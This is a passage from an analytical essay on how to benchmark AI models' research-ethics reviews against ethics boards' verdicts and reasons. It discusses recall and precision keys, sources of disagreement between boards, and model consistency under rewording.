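Supporters of scoring reasons also object that a verdict partly measures regulatory compliance. Hey and colleagues argue that boards' feedback tends to focus on compliance rather than ethical reflection. In their own case, a university board approved a proposal to collect social media videos about children and beauty products, classifying it as "exempt", a US category for low-risk studies that do not need full review. The two ethicists who read the same proposal raised 12 issues between them (the article's text gives 11, but its table lists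 12). A model that answered only "approve" would match the board's verdict without identifying any of these issues.

Compliance also takes up much of the boards' minutes. In the herbal medicine exercise, nine of the 15 boards asked about insurance, and eight asked whether the researchers would collect human tissue, which a UK law regulates. Most of the less common topics were administrative, including 37 about the information sheet and 11 about consent forms. In the sleep box exercise, 12 of the 20 boards commented on the spelling, grammar, formatting or title of the information sheet.

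Some writers think boards should mainly apply the rules consistently, because abstract ethical questions may be too difficult for them. Trace and Kolstoe disagree because new kinds of research inevitably raise problems that existing guidance does not settle.

A benchmark could score the two kinds of work separately by tagging each of the boards' concerns as a rule problem or a moral problem and reporting a score for each group. Some concerns would belong in both groups. For example, an information sheet that leaves out a serious risk breaks a rule and also misleads the people who read it. The AI review system that Ding and colleagues built divides the work similarly, with one mode that checks low-risk studies against a set of rules and another that simulates a committee discussing ten ethical dimensions.

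### How much boards' concerns overlap

Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in the boards' minutes into themes, such as the use of vouchers or the limits of confidentiality. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the boards raised it, although their list includes five that exactly half raised. Each board then received a consistency score:

Consistency score = top themes the board raised / all themes the board raised

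The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for WHEAT, so between two-thirds and three-quarters of the themes in a typical board's minutes were ones that most other boards did not raise. Only one board in the three exercises scored above 0.5. Only eight of the 130 themes from the herbal medicine trial were top themes.

The score is a poor measure of how thorough a board was. One herbal medicine board raised nine themes, including four of the eight top themes (those most boards discussed), and got the highest score in that exercise, 0.44. Another raised seven of the eight but scored only 0.19, because the score penalises long lists and this board raised 37 themes in all.

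Warren and colleagues found 47 themes in the records of the 18 Australian boards, and 11 of those themes each appeared in the records of at least half the boards. The board with the lowest consistency score, 0.17, was highly confident that other boards would reach the same decision.

Boards that discuss the same topic may disagree about it. The Australian researchers wanted data without names or addresses, and boards commented on whether this was enough to prevent anyone from identifying the families. Of those comments, 35% accepted the researchers' claim that the data were de-identified and 35% disputed it. These are shares of comments rather than boards, so one board that commented a lot could have affected them. Still, a model that called the data safe and one that called them identifiable would both have raised the theme. Trace and Kolstoe's score also fails to separate opposing views,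 because they counted positive, neutral and negative comments alike. An answer key built from reasons has to record both the topics each board raised and what it concluded about them.

The records themselves are also uneven, since some Australian boards returned full transcripts and others a single paragraph.

### Recall and precision

To build an issue-level benchmark, a tester would collect the concerns that each board recorded, merge those that make the same point and store the resulting list as the key. The model would then review the application, and a grader would match its concerns to the list. This gives two scores:

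Recall = concerns in the key that the model raised / all concerns in the key

Precision = concerns in the key that the model raised / all concerns the model raised

Recall falls when a model misses an issue in the key, and precision falls when it raises an issue that isn't there. Scoring needs both, because a model could get nearly perfect recall by listing 200 objections to every study. Trace and Kolstoe's consistency score is a form of precision, with the top themes as the key. The average herbal medicine board raised five of the eight top themes, a recall of 63%, which is a useful baseline for models.

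The scores also depend on which concerns go into the key. Suppose that five boards review the invented study of pupils' moods and raise these concerns:

| Concern | Boards that raised it | In the majority key? | In the pooled key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's silence is not consent | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody reads the answers overnight | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The £40 voucher may put pressure on pupils | 3 | Yes | Yes |
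| The leaflet has spelling mistakes | 2 | No | Yes |
| A call home could endanger a pupil with an abusive parent | 1 | No | Yes |

Model A raises the first two concerns. Model B raises the same two and the danger from an abusive parent.

| Model | Majority key: recall | Majority key: precision | Pooled key: recall | Pooled key: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 67% | 67% | 60% | 100% |

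The majority key ranks A above B because it counts B's extra concern as a false alarm, while the pooled key counts that concern as a discovery and ranks B higher. Most ethicists would presumably prefer B's review, since the extra concern could protect a child from serious harm.

The pooled key has a different fault. It counts every concern equally, so a model that mentioned the spelling mistakes instead of the abusive parent would get the same score as B. Weighting each concern by the number of boards that raised it would make this worse, because that model would then have a recall of 73%, compared with 67% for B. The number of boards that raise a concern depends on how easy it is to notice as well as how much it matters, so the tester needs a separate rating of seriousness.

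Pooling also preserves boards' mistakes. Several Australian boards objected that the original researchers still had the data after more than five years, although the application contained no promise to destroy the data by then. With a pooled key, a model that read the documents correctly would score lower on recall for not repeating this objection.

### Language models on research-ethics cases

Hey and colleagues' study has enough detail to calculate both scores for real reviews. The researchers gave the 1,700-word proposal to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times each, with nearly the same instructions as the two ethicists received. Each model raised an average of 7.6 issues per report. The table uses each ethicist's list as the key, then both lists together, and gives recall followed by precision. Each model's figures cover all five of its reports.

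| Reviewer | Ethicist 1's 5 issues | Ethicist 2's 10 issues | Both ethicists' 12 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist 1 | n/a | 30% / 60% | n/a |
| Ethicist 2 | 60% / 30% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 60% / 39% | 62% / 82% | 52% / 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% / 45% | 56% / 74% | 50% / 79% |

Each model matched each ethicist at least as well as the other ethicist did. All ten reports included the three issues that both ethicists raised. But the test used a single proposal, and the instructions listed common categories such as informed consent, privacy and vulnerable populations, which made some issues easy to find. None of the reports mentioned the environmental impact of using AI or the question of whether the study legally counted as research on human subjects, each of which one ethicist raised.

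Some of the models' apparent false alarms were reasonable. Seven of the ten reports raised data security, which neither ethicist mentioned even though the project involved storing videos of children. Hey and colleagues warn that a good review may raise few issues or none, so a longer list is not necessarily a better review.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, gave four language models seven research-ethics cases and asked who could take part, which participants were vulnerable, what the consent document should disclose, how the risks compared with the benefits and whether a placebo was justified. The four models gave broadly similar answers. With a single prompt, they gave weaker answers in some cases when judging the placebo, identifying risks and suggesting ways to reduce them, but several more specific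 prompts improved the results. The models also drafted consent documents, some of which used jargon or left out possible risks.

Other studies focus on checking documents. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* put 32 standard questions about six clinical trial applications to Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Claude was the most accurate and detected the most departures from guidance. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract information such as a study's design, risks and benefits from Japanese research documents. These skills are useful for assisting a board, but they belong mostly to the compliance score.

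### When nobody points out the problem

Questions about placebos and vulnerable participants tell a model where to look. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests of moral reasoning give away this part of the task by describing only the morally relevant facts. They divide moral competence into five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
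- judging how important each feature is
- explaining why each one matters
- reaching an overall judgment
- recognising what further information is needed

An ethics board uses all five.

In their first experiment, six language models and members of the public answered 12 published dilemmas. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each skill. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features.

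The gap was fairly small. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each source of answers a strength, β, such that:

P(assessors prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(βB − βA))

The public's strength was set at zero, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest strength, at −0.35. Assessors would therefore prefer its answer to the public's about 41% of the time. The researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each story, so this was a tougher comparison than one with a typical member of the public.

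The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five skills. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or the assessors, who were members of the public, may not have recognised better reasoning. On average, 73% of assessors agreed on which answer was better, but with about nine assessors per comparison, random choices would have produced about 64% agreement. Kilov and colleagues add that writing style may have influenced the ratings. A tester who wants to know whether a model reasons as well as an ethics board should probably not rely on untrained readers to grade the answers.

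Newer models seem less easily distracted. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 short cases with and without irrelevant material. They scored how similar in meaning each model's two lists of relevant features were for each case. The scores averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The extra material often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on their content. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the lists were correct. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

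### The grader and the wording of the key

The 2026 study did not use a language model as the grader because the grader would need the same moral skill the test was meant to measure. Most large tests of free-text reasoning use one because paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. The existing benchmark closest to an issue-level key is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover, and a language model checks whether an answer covers each one.

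Zhu and Lazar (2026) showed in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* how much the wording of such a key affects scores. They examined the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and had GPT-5.4 rewrite those it considered too specific, with a second model reviewing the changes. This changed 44% of them. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, although their answers were the same.

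Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original test underestimated the models. Some criteria combined several requirements, so an answer could make the main point and still fail. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, so the higher scores alone cannot show which version is fairer. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 89.9%, so the revised test hardly distinguished between them.

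Scores also depend on what the model is asked to write. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered between 68% and 72% of the philosophers' points in an ordinary answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked for a marking scheme instead, the same models covered between 84% and 89%. A model that leaves a concern out of its review may still be able to identify it when asked for a full list. Whether the model could have identified the concern matters less to an ethics board, because researchers can't act on a concern that was left out of the review.

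The models' marking schemes also included points that the philosophers had left out. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 such points across 11 models and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. Of the models' extra points, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma fairly or suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. Excluding that category from both sides lowers the ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points from about 2.3 to about 1.6.

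### When experts disagree about the reasons

Critics can fairly object that ethicists and boards disagree even more about reasons than about verdicts. Two ethicists shared only three of 12 issues, and 15 boards shared only a few of their 130 themes. If scoring reasons was meant to avoid the problem of boards' conflicting verdicts, it does not look like an improvement.

But a board that leaves out a concern has not necessarily rejected it. The four boards that missed the danger from an abusive parent might have agreed at once if somebody had mentioned it. A tester could check by asking every board to rate how sound and how serious each concern on the pooled list is. This would probably remove mistakes such as the supposed five-year limit on keeping data, and it would show how serious the boards think each concern is, which simple counts don't. It would not settle disputes such as whether the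 Australian data were de-identified, because boards that had considered the point still disagreed. It would also take more of the volunteers' time.

### Whether the reasons drive the verdict

A model can also give excellent reasons that have little to do with its verdict. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues develop this concern in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons), as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains. They call one obstacle to testing competence the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

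*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other difficulties that Haas and colleagues identify. Moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. The distinction between performance and competence matters most in cases that nobody has tested. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, the team considers proof of competence the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. The university's example is a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant.

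Issue-level scoring only partly meets this standard. A model could earn credit on WHEAT by raising the familiar objection to opt-out consent against every trial on newborn babies. A tester could check for this by changing the application so that the objection no longer applies. The two versions of the Australian application already allow such a test, because a model that objects to missing consent in both is not responding to the documents.

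A tester could check whether the model's stated reasons explain its verdict by correcting every problem it named and resubmitting the application, as researchers do after a request for revisions. If the model still rejects the study and raises nothing new, its stated reasons did not explain its first verdict. Some boards might also fail this test. One Australian board said the application did not meet the criteria for waiving consent but never said which criteria, so the researchers would not have known what to correct.

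## Whether disagreement between boards is information or error

The right label for a divided case depends on why the boards disagreed, which the vote count doesn't show. The boards split nine to six on the herbal medicine trial, with six rejecting it. If those six had misread the trial's safety plan, "revise" would be the right label, and a model that rejected the trial would be repeating their mistake. But if they had read everything correctly and thought a placebo was too much to ask of patients with painful infections, rejecting the trial would be a reasonable moral judgment for a model too.

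### Four sources of disagreement

Imagine scoring a board's concern about an application from 0 to 10. The board approves below 4, asks for revisions from 4 to 7 and rejects above 7. Its score on one occasion is:

Concern = average + strictness + particular view + information + chance

The average is the mean level of concern across all boards. Strictness is how far this board usually departs from the others, and its particular view is how much further it departs on this kind of case. Information is the effect of what this board read or heard that the others did not. Chance is whatever would change if the board met on another day. The table applies these terms to the invented study of pupils' moods, with made-up numbers.

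| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strictness | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Particular view | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Information | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concern | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Verdict | Approve | Revise | Reject |

Board C is a little strict and objects strongly to treating a parent's silence as consent. Board A is a little lenient. The researchers also told Board A by telephone that a psychologist would be on call at weekends, and its member who usually asks about child safety was ill that evening. If Board A reviewed the study again with everyone present and only the paperwork to go on, it would raise its score to 4 and ask for revisions, but Board C would still reject the study.

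Real boards give some evidence of each source of disagreement. *HREC members' personal values influence decision making in contentious cases* (Handal, Watson and colleagues, 2017) identifies 14 contentious issues that Australian boards face. Some members surveyed in *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members* said that colleagues begin with the information sheet, as a participant would, rather than the study plan. Others described the chair as influential, so a change of chair could change a verdict. A board professional quoted in *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit* said that research teams sometimes explain a study badly and the board has to make a judgment call. Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions* warns that a board may unknowingly contradict its own earlier decision on the same issue.

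### What a judge believes and what a judge records

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a similar breakdown for human labels of any kind. Their framework separates what a judge believes from how reliably the judge expresses it:

Label = f(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ)

Here μ is the interpretation that judges share and δ is one judge's stable departure from it, so μ + δ is what that judge believes. The other three terms can make the label differ from the belief: β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the judge's stable habits, and σ is temporary influences such as tiredness. The function f turns these five terms into one of the available labels.

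For ethics boards, the framework needs a separate term for differences in what each judge was told, which matter a great deal when researchers can answer questions at the meeting. It should also allow general strictness to be part of a judge's beliefs, rather than treating it as a habit that keeps judgments from reflecting those beliefs. The current treatment suits someone who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to notice it, but a strict ethics board may sincerely believe that protecting participants justifies a long delay.

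Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each person labeled 500 items and explained every label. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error that other items had. When they counted only labels later rejected by the same person who gave them, ambiguous items had lower odds of an error than other items (0.68 times). People mostly stood by their answers to ambiguous items even when others disagreed.

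The nine-fold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. They conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than error around a single truth, but their own estimates are more mixed. Whether one person accepted another's label varied most with how readily that person accepted labels in general (a variance of 1.16), then with the item (0.94). The tendency of particular pairs to agree, which would suggest distinct schools of thought, accounted for much less (0.23). All of these estimates are rough because they come from only four people.

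Even a stable pattern of disagreement does not prove that both sides have a defensible view, because an ethics board that misunderstands a privacy law will misapply it consistently. Chew and colleagues point out that two judges may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut or had the same training, and that a split may separate experts from novices.

### Rules or discretion

Whether a board's view counts as an error is partly a moral question, so measurement alone cannot answer it. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" faced by anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. An algorithmic process, which applies fixed rules, gives consistent decisions but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while a discretionary process can consider those factors but gives inconsistent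 decisions.

In WHEAT, the trial on milk feeds for premature babies, a rule against opt-out consent in any trial on newborns would have led all 12 boards to the same verdict. But it would have stopped them from considering that both treatments were already in common use, which arguably makes opt-out consent easier to defend.

Friesen and colleagues compare research ethics review with criminal sentencing and conclude that boards should keep their discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency. Judges in England and Wales already work under a similar compromise. According to the Sentencing Council's *A review of consistency in sentencing*, they follow the same steps under the guidelines but keep some discretion over the final sentence. Ethics boards could likewise all consider the same questions and still reach their own verdicts. If they then disagreed, that would be fairly good evidence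 of moral disagreement. The Australian exercise provides weaker evidence, because most of the nine criteria for waiving consent were missing from most boards' records.

*Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022), published by the commercial review company WCG, takes the opposing view, which comes from quality control. It argues that a good process gives nearly the same output whenever it receives the same input, so a decision should not depend much on who sits on the board, which meeting considers the study or where the study comes on the agenda. Few people would defend the effect of the agenda. The effect of membership is harder to judge, because one person may reject a study that another, after equally careful thought, would approve. Under WCG's standard, that difference is a defect in the process.

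Trace and Kolstoe take a position between these two. They accept that nobody can reduce ethics review to an algorithm, but they deny that this justifies inconsistent decisions by boards. They worry, among other things, that participants in similar studies may receive unequal treatment. This is a serious objection to leaving the inconsistency in place, but it does not show which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong.

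The case for discretion has a similar limit. Friesen and colleagues give a reason to tolerate some inconsistency if it allows boards to consider more of what matters. But this doesn't show that every split contains moral information, because discretion also allows tiredness and missed details to affect decisions.

### The defence of local boards

American boards defend variation for their own reasons. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions, all of whom favoured local review over central review. One chair compared local review to being judged by "a jury of your peers". Many interviewees felt a particular duty to protect people in their own community, some of whom were their patients. They also valued informal conversations with researchers, which can fix a problem before anyone submits an application.

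Their best examples concern facts. In one case, researchers planned to recruit young mothers at a particular hospital and teach them how to comfort their babies. The local board knew that this hospital took only private patients, while the mothers who most needed the help attended clinics for the poor, so it asked the researchers to consider offering the study at those clinics too. A distant board might easily have missed this, but it could have made the same request if someone had told it about the hospital.

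Interviewees often said that local boards reflect local values, but Klitzman found no clear example of this. A rural chair said that local people were more reluctant to join invasive studies, then attributed this to unfamiliarity with research and to long drives. Differences between boards seemed to come more from personalities and institutional history, such as fear left over from a federal audit. The chair who spoke of a jury of peers saw little disagreement between institutions, except over wording, in a research consortium he took part in. The interviewees were defending their own institutions, so the lack of a clear example counts against their claim, although 46 interviews cannot rule out real differences in values.

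Griffen Allen makes a better case for differences between boards in *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, from the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics. A board that serves active soldiers may reasonably weigh the loss of strenuous exercise differently from one that serves elderly patients. Allen does not defend boards that understate risks for financial reasons or misunderstand the regulations. Because outsiders cannot tell these failures from honest disagreement, Allen wants boards to publish and discuss their reasons.

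The disagreements in the English exercises cannot be defended as boards adapting a study to their own communities, because every board in an exercise read the same application about the same participants.

The case for treating disagreement as information is also weaker when the risk falls on people elsewhere. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experts to assess four student biology projects that someone might misuse to cause serious harm. Between eight and 11 experts assessed each project, all working from the same file. For some projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. The experts worked alone, whereas institutions usually assess such projects in groups. Still, Greene and colleagues argue that different institutions may apply different safeguards to similar projects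 and so expose the public to inconsistent standards. If an accident would harm the next town, an institution cannot justify a lax safeguard by its own community's tolerance for risk.

### The scoring rule for each answer

Chew and colleagues recommend matching the scoring method to the kind of truth the labels measure. If judges are all estimating one answer, a tester can score accuracy against a single label. If they hold different but stable views, the tester should compare the model with the spread of labels or with a particular group of judges. For ethics boards, this gives the following pairs:

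| Why the boards differ | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| Chance or oversight | The pooled verdict |
| Different information | New verdicts on a complete file |
| Reasonable moral difference | The verdict distribution |
| Legitimate local difference | The verdict of the board the model will serve |

Pooling the boards' judgments works for the first row only if the boards don't share the same mistakes, a condition that also applies to Condorcet's jury theorem. Strictness has no row of its own because a board may be strict out of habit or out of conviction.

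Supporters of distribution scoring need to separate these sources of disagreement as much as supporters of the majority verdict do. In the invented example, one board approves the study, one asks for revisions and one rejects it. Once Board A has the same information as the others and all its members are present, two boards ask for revisions, one rejects the study and none approves it. A tester who used the first set of verdicts would expect a model to approve the study a third of the time, although no board would have approved it after reviewing all the paperwork.

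When local facts explain why boards disagree, the tester can often add those facts to the case. Whether a parenting study should recruit at Hospital X is a different question once the case includes the fact that Hospital X takes only private patients. Local labels are then needed only for disagreements that remain when every board knows the same facts.

### Training a model on one board's records

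Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, propose building a model for a particular board. The work would have two stages of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on selected material:

1. Train the model on research ethics literature, law and good practice, so that it learns how ethics review works in general.
2. Train it on one institution's policies, past decisions and other records, so that it learns how that board applies the general principles.

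The model could also search the board's records while answering. If the board was about to refuse a waiver of consent that it had granted in a similar case, the model could flag the conflict and prompt the board to explain or reconsider. The board would still make the final decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose testing the model by comparing its output with the board's past decisions on similar cases, which in effect uses board-specific labels.

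Searchable precedents could reduce chance variation in decisions even without a model. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that institutions compile summaries of decided cases, partly so that a change of members does not substantially change the outcome. But a model trained on precedent would do little to make different boards agree. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect boards to keep disagreeing about risks such as damage to a participant's reputation, though each board might become more consistent with its own past decisions.

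They also warn that past decisions may contain biases and blind spots, especially about groups that earlier research excluded. Grohmann (2025) adds in *EthicAlly* that training a model on one board's decisions could amplify that board's bias. The example is a medical board prejudiced against qualitative methods, such as long interviews. Some social scientists suspect this prejudice is common.

Grohmann's prototype, EthicAlly, avoids this risk because it does not learn from one board's verdicts. It helps social scientists prepare an application before a board sees it. It sends the proposal to a general model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on international ethics codes and on principles that matter in social research, such as cultural sensitivity. But the model may have its own biases, and it has no access to local precedents unless the researcher supplies them.

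A test built on the same board's records would hide the bias that Grohmann describes. Suppose a board rejected 20 of its last 200 applications only because they relied on interviews. A model that copied this prejudice could match all 200 verdicts, for a board-specific score of 100%, while one that judged interviews fairly but otherwise agreed with the board would match 180, for a score of 90%.

A tester could look for such a prejudice by changing an application's method while keeping the risks to participants the same. The tester could also send a sample of the rejected studies to other boards. If those boards accept nearly all of them and the first board cannot give a local reason for refusing, its verdicts are poor labels even for a model that will serve that board. Board-specific labels are appropriate only where the board can defend its practice to outsiders.

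### What one verdict per board cannot show

The larger exercises recorded one verdict from each board on one case, which shows only the sum of the four sources. Two very different explanations fit the verdicts on the herbal medicine trial. Every board could be undecided and ask for revisions 60% of the time, depending on the day, or nine boards could always ask for revisions and six always reject the trial.

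Blind re-review would tell these explanations apart. The tester sends the same paperwork to the same boards some months later, disguised so that members do not recognise it. If the verdicts depended entirely on the day, each board would repeat its first verdict 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and 12 or more of the 15 boards would do so in only about 3% of such studies. If the verdicts reflected fixed views, all 15 would repeat them. For results in between, a simple formula gives the share of the variation that is stable:

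Stable share = (self-consistency − between-board agreement) / (1 − between-board agreement)

If boards repeated their own verdicts 80% of the time and agreed with each other 52% of the time, they would differ from their own earlier verdicts in 20% of cases and from each other in 48%. Stable differences between boards would then account for 58% of their disagreement (0.28 / 0.48). The other 42% would be chance, including changes in who attended.

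*Bridging health technology assessment (HTA) with multicriteria decision analyses (MCDA)* reports a small version of this design on a Canadian committee that advises on which drugs a public insurer should cover. Nine members scored the painkiller tramadol twice. Their individual scores correlated at about 0.70 between the two occasions, but the group's average was 0.44 both times. The stable average is consistent with the case for pooling, although one drug and nine people are too few to support much generalisation to ethics boards.

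To distinguish a board's general strictness from its particular view of a case, researchers need the board to review several cases, each more than once. The three boards in Angell and colleagues' study all reviewed the same 18 applications, so their records contain some information about general strictness. But no board reviewed an application twice, so an unusual verdict could reflect either a particular view of that application or chance.

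Re-review cannot show whether a board keeps its verdict because it overlooked something. To find out, the tester could collect each board's verdict and reasons, show the boards one another's reasons, and ask for a second verdict. A board that had overlooked a concern would probably change its mind. If a board kept its verdict and explained why, that would be much better evidence of moral disagreement. The tester should hide how many boards gave each reason, because some boards may otherwise follow the majority.

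Discussion may change few answers. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, members of a panel rated health states such as multiple sclerosis before and after discussing them, and changed 16 of 441 answers (3.6%). People may overlook less when rating an illness than when reviewing a long application, so boards could well change their verdicts more often.

Boards can also disagree because of which members happen to sit on them. Suppose that every board draws five members from the same population, in which 60% favour revision and 40% favour rejection, and decides by majority vote. About 32% of the boards would reject the study and the rest would ask for revisions, even though the boards do not differ in outlook. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that, in general, some variability is to be expected from such small groups. A record of individual votes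 would show that many of these boards split three to two, and that the disagreement was among members in general rather than between boards.

Members would have to record their votes privately before the discussion, which is also when Greene and colleagues advise collecting judgments. Final votes can hide members' earlier concerns. The American board that was unanimous in 97% of cases sometimes postponed a decision because its lay members worried about participants' protection, according to the National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research*. British boards vote only occasionally, so most have no count to publish.

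Members could also record how sure they are. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* studied the experts who advise the US regulator on medical devices. It classed members as uncertain if they were confident that a device was safe but not that it was effective, or the reverse. Their odds of voting against approval were nearly 12 times those of other members. Similar records from ethics boards would help a tester distinguish rejections based on firm moral objections from those based on doubts that more information might resolve.

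All three designs depend on boards letting researchers see how they work. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* argues that critics who call boards' decisions idiosyncratic need evidence from the meetings as well as the verdicts. That evidence is hard to get. Klitzman et al., in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, asked American boards that review multisite studies for permission to observe meetings and interview members. Nine of 11 academic boards took part in some way, but only seven of 30 commercial boards did, and the four largest commercial boards all refused.

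## Whether models should be as consistent as boards, or more so

The fifth proposal scores a model by whether it returns the same verdict when given the same application again. A tester can measure this by rerunning the model. The exercises did not measure this for boards, because none of them sent an application to the same board twice. Agreement between different boards is a different measure, so it cannot be used to conclude that models are more consistent than boards.

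### Repeats, rewording and different judges

"Consistency" can refer to any of these:

- self-consistency on repeats: one judge gives the same verdict when an identical case returns
- stability under rewording: one judge gives the same verdict when the wording changes and the facts do not
- agreement between judges: two judges give the same verdict on one case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured all three on the same material in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded, chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". Another model rewrote the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one kept the central conflict.

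| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same prompt) | 8.3% of posts had at least one run that differed |
| A trivial detail or one sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model | 29.2% |

The first row counts three runs rather than two, which inflates the apparent effect of repetition relative to small edits. When one run out of three differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so 8.3% of posts corresponds to about 5.5% of pairs. For GPT-4.1, about 2.6% of pairs disagree, while small edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of small edits as mostly ordinary variation, which seems to understate the effect on GPT-4.1.

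A model's self-consistency should be compared with one board re-reviewing a case, because agreement between boards also depends on how much the boards differ. Let pᵢ(v) be the chance that board i gives verdict v, and p̄(v) the average of that chance over a large pool of boards. Then, summing over the three verdicts:

Self-consistency = average over boards of Σ pᵢ(v)²

Between-board agreement = Σ p̄(v)²

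On average, boards must repeat their own verdicts at least as often as they agree with one another, because the average of the squares of several numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average.

Agreement between boards should be compared with agreement between different models, not with how often one model repeats its own verdict. A model might repeat its verdict on the herbal medicine trial 90% of the time, which is far higher than the 49% agreement between the 15 boards. But if each board would always repeat its own verdict, the model would be less consistent than any of them.

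### Like cases and large numbers

The argument for demanding consistency is that fairness requires treating like cases alike. Two groups of pupils who face the same risks in the same kind of study deserve the same protection. If a model approves one study and rejects the other, one group has grounds for complaint, and a tester can see this without knowing which verdict was right. Testing for consistency therefore needs no moral labels, which is a great advantage when boards disagree about them.

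If each case has one right verdict, then whenever a model gives different verdicts on two versions of a case, at least one is wrong. A model that changes its verdict on 24.3% of cases must therefore be wrong at least 12% of the time, averaged over the two versions. Consistency doesn't set a maximum error rate, because a model that never changes its verdict could be wrong every time.

Sensitivity to wording would also reward persistence. Suppose each rewording of a rejected application had a one-in-four chance of getting it approved. A researcher who tried five rewordings would succeed about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), without making the study any safer. Researchers who write fluently would have an advantage even on the first attempt.

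These problems are more serious when many boards use the same model. If one model advised all 67 boards that England had in 2017, and each board reviewed six studies a month, a quirk in the model could affect about 4,800 studies a year.

There is a good case for holding models to a higher standard of consistency than boards, at least when a case is only reworded. Friesen and colleagues defend inconsistency between boards as an acceptable result of letting them consider more of what matters. That defence does not cover a verdict that changes with the phrasing, because nothing that matters has changed. A board that reverses itself after hearing a new argument can explain why. Checking a model is also much easier than reconvening a board of volunteers, so there is less excuse for leaving the model's inconsistencies undetected.

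### How far framing and format move a verdict

Retelling the Reddit posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping the first person but removing the forum's own language changed 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that these rewrites may not be morally neutral, because a change of narrator can alter how intentional an act seems.

Some rewrites also added sentences meant to persuade the model, some of which had the opposite effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, those three blamed him instead.

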